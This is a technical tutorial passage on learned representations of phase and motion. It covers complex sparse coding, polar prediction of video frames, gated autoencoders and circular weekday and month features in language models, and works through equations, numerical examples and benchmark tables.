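Suppose a phase goes from 350° to 10° and the components correctly predict an advance of 20°. Plain subtraction gives a phase shift of −340°, so the error is −360°. Squaring that error would give a very large penalty, but its cosine is 1, the same as for an error of 0°.

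The cosine corresponds to von Mises noise, with the distribution

p(ν) ∝ e^(κ cos ν)

The von Mises distribution is the usual counterpart of the Gaussian for angles. The constant κ sets how concentrated it is. At κ = 0 all errors are equally likely, and at κ = 4 a typical error is about 30°. For small errors, 1 − cos ν is close to ν²/2, so the energy behaves like a squared error. For large errors it levels off, so a single element with a badly wrong phase has limited influence on w.

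### The update for the coefficients

Let eᵢ be the error φ̇ᵢ − [Dw]ᵢ. A small increase in wₘ changes eᵢ by −Dᵢₘ times that increase, and the derivative of −κ cos e is κ sin e. The derivative of the penalty is 2βw/(σ² + w²). Gradient descent on the energy therefore gives

Δwₘ ∝ κ Σᵢ Dᵢₘ sin eᵢ − 2βwₘ/(σ² + wₘ²)

The rule that Cadieu and Olshausen printed in 2008 has a plus sign before the penalty's derivative, but an implementation needs a minus sign there. With the plus sign, a coefficient of 0.1 with no support from any phase would grow instead of shrinking, and the code would not be sparse. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because their energy and their rule for D are both correct.

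The rule for the components is

ΔDᵢₘ ∝ κ Σₜ wₘ(t) sin eᵢ(t)

If element i turns further than predicted whenever component m is positive, its weight in that component rises. After each update, the algorithm rescales every component to unit length.

### What a translation looks like in D

When a whole patch moves right by 1 pixel, the phase of an element with vertical stripes shifts by 45° if its wavelength is 8 pixels and by 90° if its wavelength is 4 pixels. The shift is proportional to spatial frequency, so a component that represents this motion needs weights in the same proportion, here 45° and 90° if w is measured in pixels.

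How far a wave's phase turns also depends on its orientation. An 8-pixel wave turns by only 22.5° if the line perpendicular to its stripes is at 60° to the direction of motion, and horizontal stripes moving horizontally do not change phase at all. When each element is plotted at its peak in the plane of spatial frequencies, the weights form a linear ramp that rises in the direction of motion and is negative on the opposite side. The plot also accounts for the arbitrary direction in which each element's phase turns, because reversing that direction moves the element's peak to the opposite side of the plane.

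A single element determines only part of the velocity (the aperture problem), while a ramp across many orientations determines all of it. Two ramps, one for horizontal and one for vertical motion, would in principle represent every rigid translation at every speed.

Suppose the measured shifts of the two vertical elements are slightly wrong, at 40° and 100°. Without the sparsity penalty, the best coefficient is 1.07. It predicts 48° and 96°, so the errors are −8° and 4°.

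A movement of 3 pixels is harder because of phase wrapping. The true shifts are 135° and 270°, but 270° is indistinguishable from −90°. Least squares on 135° and −90° would give w = −0.2, a slow movement in the wrong direction. With the cosine, w = 3 fits both shifts perfectly.

Gradient descent can still miss the best solution. At w = 0, the 4-pixel element has the larger weight and pulls the coefficient down, and the search ends at w = −1. That value fits the fine wave exactly but is 180° wrong for the coarse one. The cosine puts the best solution in the right place but leaves other minima around it, so fast motion remains a problem for the second layer, much as it is for the fixed-filter methods.

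### How the second layer changes the phases

When both layers run together, the phase of each element has to satisfy the image and the components at once. Using the residual r and the picture Q a quarter turn ahead, as in the first layer, the update becomes

Δφᵢ(t) ∝ aᵢ(t) Σₓ r Q − κ sin eᵢ(t) + κ sin eᵢ(t+1)

The first term moves the phase towards the image. The second moves it towards the predicted shift from the previous frame, and the third does the same for the shift to the next frame.

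Only the image term is proportional to the amplitude, so the components matter most where the feature is weak. For an orthonormal pair that overlaps no other element, the image term is aL sin(θ − φ), where L and θ are the length and angle of the pair's response. With κ = 0.2, a response angle of 105°, a predicted phase of 45° and the next frame ignored, the phase of a strong feature (a = 0.8, L = 1) settles at 94°, close to the response angle, while that of a weak feature (a = 0.1, L = 0.3) settles at 52°, close to the predicted phase.

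This is a sensible way to treat noise, since phase is least reliable at low amplitude. But when every w is zero, the predicted shift is zero, so the energy holds weak features still even if they are moving slowly.

Olshausen and colleagues obtained regular phases with the full model, as these terms should produce. Their plot, which covers six coefficients, cannot establish that the steadier phases are also more accurate, because the energy function favors phases that agree with the components. A test on a synthetic video with known motion would settle whether they are more accurate.

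### The components learned from movies

Cadieu and Olshausen show 16 of the 100 components, chosen at random, and plot each one twice, once over the positions of the first-layer elements and once over their spatial frequencies. Some have weights across the whole 20×20 patch, and others only in one region. Several show the linear ramp of rigid translation.

To see what a component does to an image, they took still patches, switched on one coefficient, and let the phases turn. They describe four components, each applied to four different patches:

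- One moves the whole patch along a 45° diagonal.
- One produces vertical motion in the lower part only. A strong edge there moves while an edge in the upper part stays fixed.
- One moves the left and right halves horizontally in opposite directions, so that vertical stripes crowd together or spread apart.
- One warps the upper part of the patch, in what looks like a local rotation.

The dilation's phase shifts follow from the same arithmetic as those of translation, except that the velocity depends on position. If a patch stretches horizontally by 5% about its centre, a point 6 pixels to the right moves 0.3 pixels right, and a point 6 pixels to the left moves 0.3 pixels left. The phase of an element with an 8-pixel period changes by 13.5° at the right point and by −13.5° at the left. Any smooth pattern of motion gives a list of phase shifts, and D can store that list if the movements are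 small. Larger movements also change the amplitudes, which D does not describe.

In each case the motion was similar whatever the patch contained. Cadieu and Olshausen call such a component a transformational invariant, and compare it to what a soccer ball and a football flying through the air have in common.

Cadieu and Olshausen believe that some components come from temporal aliasing in the movies, and they list others as unknown. Aliasing is plausible because a 4-pixel wave moving 3 pixels per frame looks exactly like one moving 1 pixel backwards. A component that learned a phase change of −90° for this wave and 135° for the 8-pixel wave would fit the 3-pixel motion. At half the speed, it would wrongly predict −45° for the 4-pixel wave instead of 135°.

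The evidence for all this is largely visual. Cadieu and Olshausen do not count how many components fall into each class, and write that they are "actively seeking methods to quantify" them. Their abstract describes the units as selective for speed and direction, but they do not measure how a coefficient responds to patterns of known speed and direction. But in the equation, doubling w doubles every phase shift, which suggests that the coefficient of an ideal translation component grows with speed instead of peaking at a preferred speed. The ramps are the most convincing evidence, because the shift theorem predicts their shape and nothing in the energy imposes it.

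### Adding patterns of amplitude

Cadieu and Olshausen ended the 2008 paper with a plan to model amplitudes as well as phases, and did so in a larger model published in 2012. Cadieu's code for that model has two second-layer matrices. D still holds the phase components, and a new matrix, B, holds amplitude components. Each amplitude component, like each phase component, has one weight for every first-layer element.

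The amplitude units receive the amplitudes of the first-layer code, and the motion units receive its phases. An amplitude unit can therefore represent which features are present together, but not where each feature is in its cycle. After training on natural movies, the amplitude units represent extended contours, edges that span several scales, textures, and the boundaries between textures. For instance, a long contour activates a row of elements with similar orientations, and their amplitudes stay high together while the contour drifts by a pixel or two. The motion units again learned translations, over regions of different sizes and in different directions, along with more complex deformations.

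This split is attractive because each half can use a simple linear sum, but it leaves out the relative phases within a frame. Two edges that line up and two that are slightly offset can have the same amplitudes and differ in these relative phases. The phase components describe only how phases change between frames. Chuang and Olshausen, who adapted the 2012 model, represent structure by patterns of phase as well as amplitude, and propose this approach as a basis for modelling the next visual area, V2.

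### Predicting the next frame from phase

The second layer learns regularities in phase shifts but does not use them to predict anything ahead of time. Fiquet and Simoncelli (2023), in *A polar prediction model for learning to represent visual transformations*, make prediction the whole objective. Their model takes two successive frames, measures how far each coefficient has turned, and turns it by the same angle again:

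ẑ(t+1) = δ(t) z(t), with δ(t) = z(t) z*(t−1) / (|z(t)| |z(t−1)|)

The factor δ is a complex number of length 1 whose angle is the latest phase shift. If z was 3 + 4j and is now −4 + 3j, the product z(t) z*(t−1) is 25j, and dividing by the two amplitudes, 5 × 5, gives δ = j. The prediction is j(−4 + 3j) = −3 − 4j, which is another quarter turn at the same amplitude.

The calculation never extracts an angle, so the jump at 360° doesn't affect it. The half-wavelength limit doesn't matter here either, unlike in frame interpolation, because a wave that turns by 225° per frame and one that turns by −135° have the same phase one full frame later.

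Training adjusts the filters to minimise the squared prediction error,

Σₜ ‖x(t+1) − W diag(δ(t)) W* x(t)‖²

where x(t) is a frame, W* computes the coefficients and W rebuilds the image from the advanced ones. There is no sparsity penalty and no penalty on amplitude changes. Inference takes one pass instead of an iterative search. Fiquet and Simoncelli argue that selecting a sparse subset of coefficients introduces jumps that fit badly with continuous transformations. Using the same filters in both directions costs almost nothing: when they trained separate sets for analysis and synthesis, the score barely changed and the two sets became aligned during training.

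The first tests used patches with known transformations, made from 100 images of 16×16 pixels. For translations that wrap around at the edges, the filters became pairs of plane waves a quarter cycle apart. For rotations, they became pairs of circular patterns, like the pinwheel described earlier. When the patches came from a window sliding over a larger image, the filters became localised waves, though some had no clear structure. When translations and rotations were mixed, some filters suited translations and others suited rotations, because the model can adapt its phase shifts to each clip but uses the same filters for all clips.

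### Results on natural video

Fiquet and Simoncelli mainly used the DAVIS videos, with 60 clips for training and 30 for testing. They converted the clips to greyscale and reduced them to 128×128 pixels. The clips run at 25 frames per second and last about three seconds. The researchers also used a set of van Hateren's animal films, cut into 292 training and 33 test snippets of 11 frames each.

Their main version applies the learned filters at several image scales. They compared it with these alternatives:

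- copying the last frame
- motion compensation, which matches 8×8-pixel blocks between the two observed frames and moves them on by the same displacement
- the same phase extrapolation in a steerable pyramid, whose filters are fixed
- two neural networks with 20 nonlinear layers each, a plain convolutional network and a U-net, which also works at several resolutions

The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where higher is better and 3 dB more means half the squared error.

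| Method | DAVIS, training | DAVIS, test | Van Hateren, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy last frame | 21.32 | 20.02 | 26.41 |
| Motion compensation | 23.83 | 22.37 | 27.93 |
| Fixed steerable pyramid | 25.13 | 23.82 | 28.83 |
| Polar prediction | 25.31 | 24.11 | 29.11 |
| Convolutional network | 25.78 | 23.58 | 29.09 |
| U-net | 26.91 | 23.94 | 29.26 |

Polar prediction is best on the DAVIS test clips, and the U-net is best on the animal films. Both margins are small, about 4% of the squared error. Most of the gain over motion compensation seems to come from extrapolating phase rather than from learning the filters. On DAVIS, the fixed pyramid is 1.45 dB better than motion compensation, and the learned filters add another 0.29 dB. The pyramid is a strong baseline, since Fiquet and Simoncelli chose its number of scales and orientations to maximise its performance.

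Both networks fit the DAVIS training clips better than polar prediction does, but their performance drops more on new clips. Sixty clips is a small training set for networks of this size, so a larger one might well reverse the ranking on new clips. Polar prediction has far fewer trainable parameters, with 7,744 against 666,496 for the convolutional network and 591,041 for the U-net. However, it is slower than the U-net, taking 9.7 milliseconds to process an 11-frame snippet compared with 2.7.

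Fiquet and Simoncelli also trained a more flexible predictor that learns a rule for combining the two frames, from squared sums of coefficients in groups of four. Phase extrapolation is one of the rules it could learn. This predictor scored 24.04 on the DAVIS test clips, no better than the version with phase built in.

The filters that polar prediction learned from DAVIS were selective for orientation and spatial frequency. They also formed quadrature pairs, but the architecture had again already grouped them in twos.

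### What steady phase leaves out

The formula assumes that amplitudes stay constant and phases advance at a constant rate, which fails when an object speeds up or passes behind another. It also treats every coefficient separately, a problem that Cadieu and Olshausen's components could help with. For example, if an edge has just appeared and is standing still, its coefficient might be 1 now and −0.02 in the previous frame because of noise. Then δ is −1 and the predicted coefficient is −1, which swaps light and dark. A model that shared phase shifts across elements could give the tiny earlier value little weight and use the motion of the neighbours.

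Minimizing squared error blurs predictions when the future is uncertain. If an edge might go either left or right, the prediction with the lowest expected error is an average of the two outcomes. *Visual Temporal Prediction* (Fiquet, 2024) addresses this by training a deep network to remove noise from the next frame, given the previous ones. Running the network repeatedly, starting from noise, produces samples of possible next frames. On synthetic videos of overlapping disks, each sample showed one disk or the other in front when the past frames left the order ambiguous. This method no longer represents phase explicitly. In separate work on models of the visual system, Fiquet outlines a cascade of two prediction stages, in which the second is intended to extract slower and more abstract features from the first stage's output.

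## Gated autoencoders and learned phase shifts

Fiquet and Simoncelli's predictor multiplies the coefficients of two frames to find how far each coefficient has turned. Gated autoencoders, an older family of networks, rely on such products throughout. A gated autoencoder multiplies learned filter responses to one image by those to another, and uses the products to describe the transformation between the images. It never stores a phase for either image.

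### Why adding fails and multiplying works

Suppose a unit should signal that a pattern has moved right by one pixel, whatever the pattern is. An obvious design applies one filter to the first image and a copy of that filter, shifted right by one pixel, to the second, then adds the two responses. If the first image matches its filter perfectly and then moves right by one pixel, both responses are 1 and the sum is 2.

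But real images are mixtures of many patterns, so a single filter rarely matches an image perfectly. Konda, Memisevic and Michalski (2013) point out in *Learning to encode motion using spatio-temporal synchrony* that the threshold on the sum must then be lower, which causes false alarms.

| Case | First response | Second response | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match, pattern moves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
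| Partial match, pattern moves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Perfect match, different pattern follows | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial match with light and dark exchanged, pattern moves | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 |

A partial match that moves and a perfect match that disappears have the same sum, so no threshold on the sum can separate them, but their products are 0.25 and 0. The product behaves like a logical AND because it is large only if both responses are large, while the sum behaves more like an OR.

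Konda and colleagues illustrate the problem using filters that explain 50% of the variance in each image. For patches of unit length, the response is the square root of the share of variance explained, so the exact tie in the table occurs at 25%, not 50%. This hardly weakens the argument, since one filter usually explains much less than 25% of the variance in a natural patch.

Memisevic (2012) makes the same point with raw pixels in *Learning to relate images*. If the row (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), we can multiply every pixel of the first row by every pixel of the second. The products that link each pixel to its right-hand neighbour add up to 2, and those that link each pixel to the pixel in the same position add up to 0. The products for a leftward shift add up to 1 because two unrelated bright pixels happen to be in the right places, so products greatly reduce the influence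 of content but don't remove it.

The energy model squares the sum, which also produces the product, since (p + q)² = 2pq + p² + q². For a single pair of filters this doesn't break the tie, because both sums are 1 and so are their squares. Squaring works better when a unit adds squares over many filters. If all images have the same contrast, the p² and q² terms add up to roughly the same total for every image pair.

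### From three-way weights to factors

Memisevic traces the term "mapping unit" to a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. A more direct precursor is the bilinear image model that Olshausen, Cadieu and two co-workers published in 2007. It has one group of variables for what an image contains and another for how it has been transformed, and its output is linear in either group when the other is fixed. Inferring both groups at once is difficult because each depends on the other, so Olshausen's team also described a version that takes the first image as given and infers only the transformation.

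In *Unsupervised Learning of Image Transformations*, Memisevic and Hinton (2006) built a probabilistic model of this conditional kind, later called the gated Boltzmann machine. It has a separate weight wᵢⱼₖ for every combination of a pixel i in the first image, a pixel j in the second and a mapping unit k. With two 40×40-pixel patches and 100 mapping units, the model has 256 million weights.

Memisevic and Hinton (2010), in *Learning to Represent Spatial Transformations with Factored Higher-Order Boltzmann Machines*, replaced these weights by a sum over factors:

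wᵢⱼₖ = Σ_f U_fi V_fj W_kf

Each factor f has one filter for the first image, one filter for the second, and one weight for each mapping unit. With 100 factors, the same model needs only 330,000 weights.

Memisevic turned the model into a gated autoencoder in 2011, replacing the sampling used to train a Boltzmann machine with a reconstruction error that ordinary backpropagation can minimise. In its basic form, the mapping units are

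m = σ(W(Ux · Vy))

where x and y are the two images. Ux and Vy are lists of filter responses, and the dot multiplies matching entries. W forms weighted sums of the products, and σ squashes each sum, typically to a value between 0 and 1. Lattner and Grachten (2017), in *Improving Content-Invariance in Gated Autoencoders for 2D and 3D Object Rotation*, give the two reconstructions, which without their extra pooling step are

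ŷ = Vᵀ(Wᵀm · Ux)

x̂ = Uᵀ(Wᵀm · Vy)

The mapping units set a gain for each factor. To rebuild the second image, the network multiplies each response to the first image by its gain and uses the result as the weight on the matching filter in V. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖².

The four-pixel pair from earlier illustrates this. The filters for the first image are (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The filters for the second image are the same but shifted right by one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping round. The image (0, 0.8, 0.2, −0.6) gives responses of 0.6 and 0.8 with the first pair of filters. Its shifted copy, (−0.6, 0, 0.8, 0.2), gives the same responses with the shifted pair. If both gains are 1, the network rebuilds the copy as (−0.7, −0.1, 0.7, 0.1). Each pixel is 0.1 too low because the filters cannot represent uniform brightness.

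The network can also apply the same code to a new image to make an analogy. It infers m from one pair, such as a digit and its rotated copy, and then uses m to rotate another digit.

Training needs some care. Lattner and Grachten normalise the contrast of every image, switch off half of the inputs at random, encourage sparse activity, and keep the filters at similar lengths. A more basic problem is that the network calculates m from y and then uses m to rebuild y, and nothing in the loss stops m from containing some of the image's content along with the transformation.

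### Planes shared by a family of transformations

The filters in the example were designed for a single shift. *On multi-view feature learning* (Memisevic, 2012) explains how one set of planes can serve a whole family of transformations. It writes the transformation as a matrix L, so that y = Lx, and assumes L is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles. Any reordering of the pixels is orthogonal, including a shift that wraps around, and many ordinary movements are close to reorderings.

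An orthogonal matrix divides the space of images into planes and turns each plane by some angle. There may also be a few single directions left over, which it keeps or reverses. Each plane is an invariant subspace, because the transformation maps it into itself. For a shift, the cosine and sine waves of one frequency span such a plane, and the angle is the wave's phase shift. For a rotation of the picture, the planes contain ring-shaped waves like the pinwheel described earlier.

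Two transformations A and B commute if their order makes no difference, so that AB = BA. Shifts commute, since moving by 2 pixels and then 3 is the same as moving by 3 and then 2. Suppose that v is an eigenvector of B, so that Bv = λv. Here v is complex, its real and imaginary parts span one of the planes, and the angle of λ determines how far B turns that plane. Then

B(Av) = A(Bv) = λ(Av)

so Av is also an eigenvector of B with the same λ. If λ belongs to only one direction, Av must be a multiple of v, and v is therefore an eigenvector of A as well. The two transformations share their planes and differ only in how far they turn each one.

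Shifts and rotations don't commute. An object at the centre that moves right and then rotates a quarter turn about the centre ends up above or below it. If it rotates first, it ends up to the right of the centre. A network trained on both kinds of movement therefore needs separate filters for each, and Memisevic's network learned them. On ten-frame movies in which random dots rotated for five frames and then drifted for five, some filters were active only in the first half and others only in the second.

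### The angle from a sum of two products

Let an orthonormal filter pair have responses (aₓ cos φₓ, aₓ sin φₓ) to the first image and (aᵧ cos φᵧ, aᵧ sin φᵧ) to the second. To detect a turn of θ, rotate the first image's filters within their plane so that they give a phase of φₓ + θ. Then multiply the matching responses and add the two products:

r = aₓ cos(φₓ + θ) · aᵧ cos φᵧ + aₓ sin(φₓ + θ) · aᵧ sin φᵧ

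r = aₓ aᵧ cos(φᵧ − φₓ − θ)

For given amplitudes, r is largest when the phase shift φᵧ − φₓ equals θ. In the four-pixel example, the unshifted pair gives (0.6, 0.8) for the first image and (−0.8, 0.6) for the second. A detector tuned to 90° rotates the first vector to (−0.8, 0.6), and its dot product with the second vector is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. A detector tuned to 45° gives 0.71, one tuned to 0° gives 0, and one tuned to 270° gives −1.

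Both products are necessary. The table shows a detector for 90° when the phase really does shift by 90° but starts from different values.

| Phase in first image | Phase in second image | First product | Second product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 135° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90° | 180° | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum depends on the amplitudes but not on the starting phase. A weak feature, with an amplitude of 0.4 in both images, gives only 0.16 when it turns by the correct 90°. A strong feature, with an amplitude of 1 in both, gives slightly more, 0.17, when it turns by just 10°.

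Dividing by aₓaᵧ would isolate the cosine, but the result would be very unstable at small amplitudes. An image with almost no component in a plane barely changes when that plane is rotated. Memisevic calls this the subspace aperture problem, by analogy with the aperture problem in optical flow. The proposed remedy is to keep the amplitudes and let each mapping unit pool detectors from many planes, so that some are likely to be strong for any image.

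If pooling covers every plane with equal weight, a unit's response to the transformation it is tuned to is the sum of the squared amplitudes, which is the same for all images of equal contrast. Its response to other transformations still depends on the image, so even ideal pooling leaves some image content in the code. For example, suppose a unit tuned to a shift of 2 pixels receives an image that has moved by 1 pixel. The phase error is 45° for an 8-pixel wave and 90° for a 4-pixel wave, so an image made only of the 8-pixel wave gives 0.71 of the full response, and an image made only of the 4-pixel wave gives 0.

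### What the networks learned

Memisevic and Hinton trained the factored Boltzmann machine on patches of random dots, from 8×8 to 40×40 pixels, with about a tenth of the pixels on. The model usually had 100 factors, and it had between 50 and 200 mapping units. Training on shifts produced filters shaped like plane waves, and training on rotations produced circular ones. The dots have no edges or other structure within an image, so the shapes of the filters must come from the transformations. Natural movies can't isolate this effect as cleanly, because still photographs already contain enough structure to produce quadrature pairs.

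In *Learning to relate images*, Memisevic trained a gated autoencoder with 256 factors and 128 mapping units on ten-frame movies of drifting dots. Speed and direction varied between movies but stayed constant within each one. Each factor learned a wave that advanced by a constant phase from frame to frame, so different factors suited different speeds, frequencies and orientations. A related experiment forced the factors to work in pairs, and each pair learned filters that were approximately in quadrature.

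A drawback of the factored design is that each factor has a fixed phase difference between its two filters. Bauer and Memisevic (2013), in *Feature grouping from spatially constrained multiplicative interaction*, measured these differences after training on shifted dots and found a range of them at each frequency and orientation, each requiring its own filter pair. Their alternative divides the filters into small groups and, within each group, multiplies every filter for the first image by every filter for the second. A group with three filters per image then gives nine products instead of three.

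They tested both designs on random 13×13-pixel patches. A simple classifier received only the mapping units as input and had to identify one of four shift directions or one of ten rotation angles. Each row of the table compares models with the same number of parameters, so the grouped model has fewer filters.

| Filters, standard / grouped | Shifts, standard | Shifts, grouped | Rotations, standard | Rotations, grouped |
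|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 / 44 | 89.7% | 81.7% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| 225 / 121 | 92.4% | 92.6% | 91.5% | 94.7% |
| 441 / 237 | 92.2% | 93.4% | 90.8% | 95.7% |
| 900 / 483 | 91.3% | 93.2% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

Grouping helps with rotations except in the smallest model, but for shifts the improvement is at most about two percentage points. Bauer and Memisevic also compared products with squared sums. Both did reasonably well, but products did slightly better, and their advantage grew as the training set shrank.

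Memisevic trained a network with 2,000 factors and 200 mapping units only on rotating random dots, then used it to recognise handwritten digits at any angle. Memisevic took the sums of products within each plane, before the mapping units pooled them. For a single image multiplied by itself, each sum is a² cos θ, where the filters fix θ. Rotating the digit changes the phase but not the sum.

A logistic regression classifier using these features did about as well as, or better than, nearest-neighbour matching on the raw images at every training set size. With half the training images, it did about as well as nearest-neighbour matching did with all of them. Memisevic calls this a way to "harness the aperture problem", because the features' dependence on image content helps with recognising objects, even though it makes them worse at encoding transformations. However, the features leave out the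 relative phases of different planes, so they cannot distinguish all shapes.

### Detecting a match and ignoring content

Konda and colleagues argue that mapping units and energy models combine two separate jobs. One is to detect synchrony, meaning that a filter and its transformed copy respond equally to successive frames. The other is to make the result independent of what is moving.

If the transformation is an orthogonal matrix P, the second filter is w₂ = Pw₁ and the second image is y = Px, then

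w₂ᵀy = w₁ᵀPᵀPx = w₁ᵀx

The transformation therefore guarantees synchrony, but synchrony in a single filter pair isn't enough to infer the transformation, because unrelated images can give equal responses by chance. A detector has to combine evidence from many pairs. The product of two responses is also only a rough test of whether they are equal, since 2 and 0.5 have the same product as 1 and 1. It does reliably exclude cases where either response is close to zero.

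Because invariance is a separate task, Konda and colleagues leave it out while learning the filters. Their fastest method, synchrony K-means, finds the factor with the largest product for each input and updates only that factor. When they later grouped the learned features with ordinary clustering, the features in each group had similar orientations and positions but a mixture of frequencies and phases. This makes sense for translation, which shifts the phases of all frequencies together, so pooling over phase alone would have missed part of the pattern.

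They then used the features to recognise actions in film clips from the Hollywood2 dataset. The scores are mean average precision, where higher is better.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| K-means without products | 42.1 |
| Autoencoder without products | 42.7 |
| Synchrony K-means | 50.5 |
| Synchrony autoencoder | 51.8 |
| Gated Boltzmann machine | 46.6 |
| Independent subspace analysis | 53.3 |

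Products raised the scores by 8 to 9 points. The two sets of filters were identical for these videos, so each product was the square of one filter's response to a block of ten frames. Independent subspace analysis, which pools while it learns, still scored slightly higher. Separating the jobs mainly saved time. Synchrony K-means trained in two or three minutes, compared with one to two hours for subspace analysis and two to three days for the gated Boltzmann machine. The recognition system also pooled features over each clip afterwards, so these scores don't show that pooling is unnecessary.

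Lattner and Grachten train for invariance directly by exchanging codes between image pairs. If two pairs show the same rotation, the code from one should also rebuild the images in the other. They have no labels for which pairs share a rotation, so they pick a code at random from the nearest neighbours of the current one and add the resulting reconstruction error to the loss. Early in training, neighbouring codes may reflect similar content instead of similar rotations, so the weight of this term starts at zero. For the digits, it rises to 1 over 3,000 passes through the data, while the number of neighbours increases to ten.

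They measured how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the rotation from the codes, and how well codes transferred between pairs with the same rotation.

| Test | Angle error, standard | Angle error, with exchange | Transfer error, standard | Transfer error, with exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 20° steps | 0.198° | 0.054° | 0.0216 | 0.0149 |
| Digits, angles halfway between the training steps | 0.344° | 0.128° | 0.0250 | 0.0213 |
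| Digits, all whole degrees | 1.206° | 0.954° | 0.0194 | 0.0171 |
| Photographed 3D objects | 0.650° | 0.323° | 0.0241 | 0.0061 |

The angle errors on 20° steps are less impressive than they look, since a classifier that is off by one step in 1% of cases has an average error of 0.2°. The improvement on 3D objects is more convincing, because the standard network could hardly transfer those rotations to new objects, and the exchange reduced the transfer error by three quarters.

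Some ambiguity remains with any training method. A handwritten "1" looks much the same after a half turn, so a pair of identical images could show a rotation of 0° or 180°. When Lattner and Grachten applied the code from such a pair to a "2", the output showed two overlapping copies of the digit, one rotated 180° from the other. A figure with this symmetry contains only ring-shaped waves with an even number of cycles, and a half turn brings each of them back to the same phase. The planes for odd numbers of cycles, which could distinguish 0° from 180°, have zero amplitude.

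### Neural Phase Correlation

Most of these experiments used small patches and a single transformation for each image pair. In June 2026, Reynolds extended the design to dense correspondence, which gives every pixel its own displacement. Neural Phase Correlation applies 128 learned filter pairs to each image at regularly spaced points. If p and q are the two-number responses of matching pairs, it calculates

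p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = aₓ aᵧ cos(φᵧ − φₓ)

p₁q₂ − p₂q₁ = aₓ aᵧ sin(φᵧ − φₓ)

In the four-pixel example, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, which means a turn of 90°. The cosine and sine together specify any angle, so the network doesn't need a separate detector for each one. Reynolds divides both numbers by the length of the vector they form to get the angle, and passes the length on as a separate input. Later layers can then give less weight to a weak feature without changing its angle.

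The network also checks whether each plane is invariant at each location. A rotation preserves length, so p and q should be equally long. The test is

(‖q‖ − ‖p‖)² / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

which is 0.01 for lengths of 1 and 0.9, and 0.9 for lengths of 1 and 0.4. At each location, the network keeps the 64 pairs with the smallest values and ignores the rest. Reynolds proves that for an orthogonal transformation, a plane that is not invariant has essentially no chance of giving exactly zero. Small values can still occur by chance, however, and the network selects by size.

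This selection improved the filters as well as the estimates. On heart scans, Reynolds measured the overlap of anatomical regions after alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.831 with one pair per location, 0.857 with 64, and 0.841 with all 128. The filters looked like clean Gabor patterns when few pairs were active and like noise when all of them were. Selecting pairs therefore seems to act like a sparsity penalty.

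A learned decoder turns the angles into displacements. The model moves the first image by these displacements and repeats the whole process ten times, so a large deformation becomes a series of small ones. Reynolds reports an average score of 0.863 on the heart scans, compared with 0.842 for the standard alignment network VoxelMorph when retrained with the same loss. With the loss used in earlier work, the model scored 0.828, below the best published result of 0.837. The design is competitive, but its ranking depends on the training loss. It also assumes that the transformation is approximately orthogonal within each patch, and it cannot match patches that are far apart.

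Besides images, Reynolds tried the method on simulated wavefunctions of a quantum harmonic oscillator, in which the phase of each energy state's coefficient turns at a rate proportional to the state's energy. The network received pairs of wavefunctions but not the time between them, and its 16 filters matched the 16 known states almost perfectly. For time gaps up to 0.6, in natural units, it also recovered the energies after correction by a single constant. For gaps up to 1.7, the recovered energies split into two inconsistent sets, starting at the first state whose phase could turn by more than 360° between the two wavefunctions.

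Reynolds attributes the split to phase wrapping, but this is probably only part of the explanation. With gaps up to 0.6, the six highest states could also turn by more than 360°, yet their energies were still correct. The filters were correct in both cases, so the method can find the right planes even when the angles are ambiguous.

### A stored phase and a phase difference

Cadieu and Olshausen's first layer computes phases for each frame, and the second layer subtracts them to get the phase shifts. A gated autoencoder goes directly from two images to a function of the phase difference. The zero of phase in each element is arbitrary, but it cancels in the difference when both images use the same filter pair, because rotating the pair in its plane adds the same angle to both phases, φₓ and φᵧ. The direction of positive rotation remains arbitrary.

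Products also limit the effect of phase noise in weak features. A feature with an amplitude of 0.05 in both frames gives a product of at most 0.0025, however much noise has changed its phase. A model that stores phases has to check the amplitude separately.

Computing the products takes one pass, while sparse coding needs an iterative search. But plain filter responses don't compete the way the elements of a sparse code do, so one edge can yield products in many overlapping factors. Phase wrapping affects both approaches.

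The main disadvantage of a phase difference is that it doesn't specify either phase. A feature that goes from 0° to 90° gives the same summed product as one that goes from 100° to 190°. A gated autoencoder therefore needs one image to rebuild the other, whereas amplitudes and phases are enough to rebuild an image on their own. Stored phases are also easier to reuse. For ten frames, a model can store ten phases per element and calculate any of the 45 differences from them, but a network based on products has to process each pair of frames it compares.

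Gated autoencoders also need training data that comes in meaningful pairs. In video, the order of the frames provides the pairs. For data with no natural order, someone has to choose which inputs to pair, and that choice determines which transformations the network can learn. Complex-valued sparse coding without its smoothness penalty can learn two-dimensional elements from unpaired inputs.

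## Circular weekdays and months in language models

Much research on language models has assumed that each concept has a single direction in activation space. A direction can represent how strongly a concept is present, but a cycle needs at least two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) showed that some concepts take up more than one dimension. They found rings of weekdays and months in three models with public weights: GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

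### When a feature needs two dimensions

Any two unrelated features can share a plot, so a picture in two dimensions doesn't prove much. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- The parts form a mixture. Some inputs have b = 0 and vary only in a, and the other inputs form a separate group that doesn't overlap with them.

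A place's latitude and longitude could be independent parts of this kind. A dog's breed would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction and only one could be active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation splits it in either way. Points spread around a circle of radius 1 are irreducible. Their two coordinates depend on each other after any rotation, because if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0. A line also meets a circle at no more than two points, so it can't contain most of the circle.

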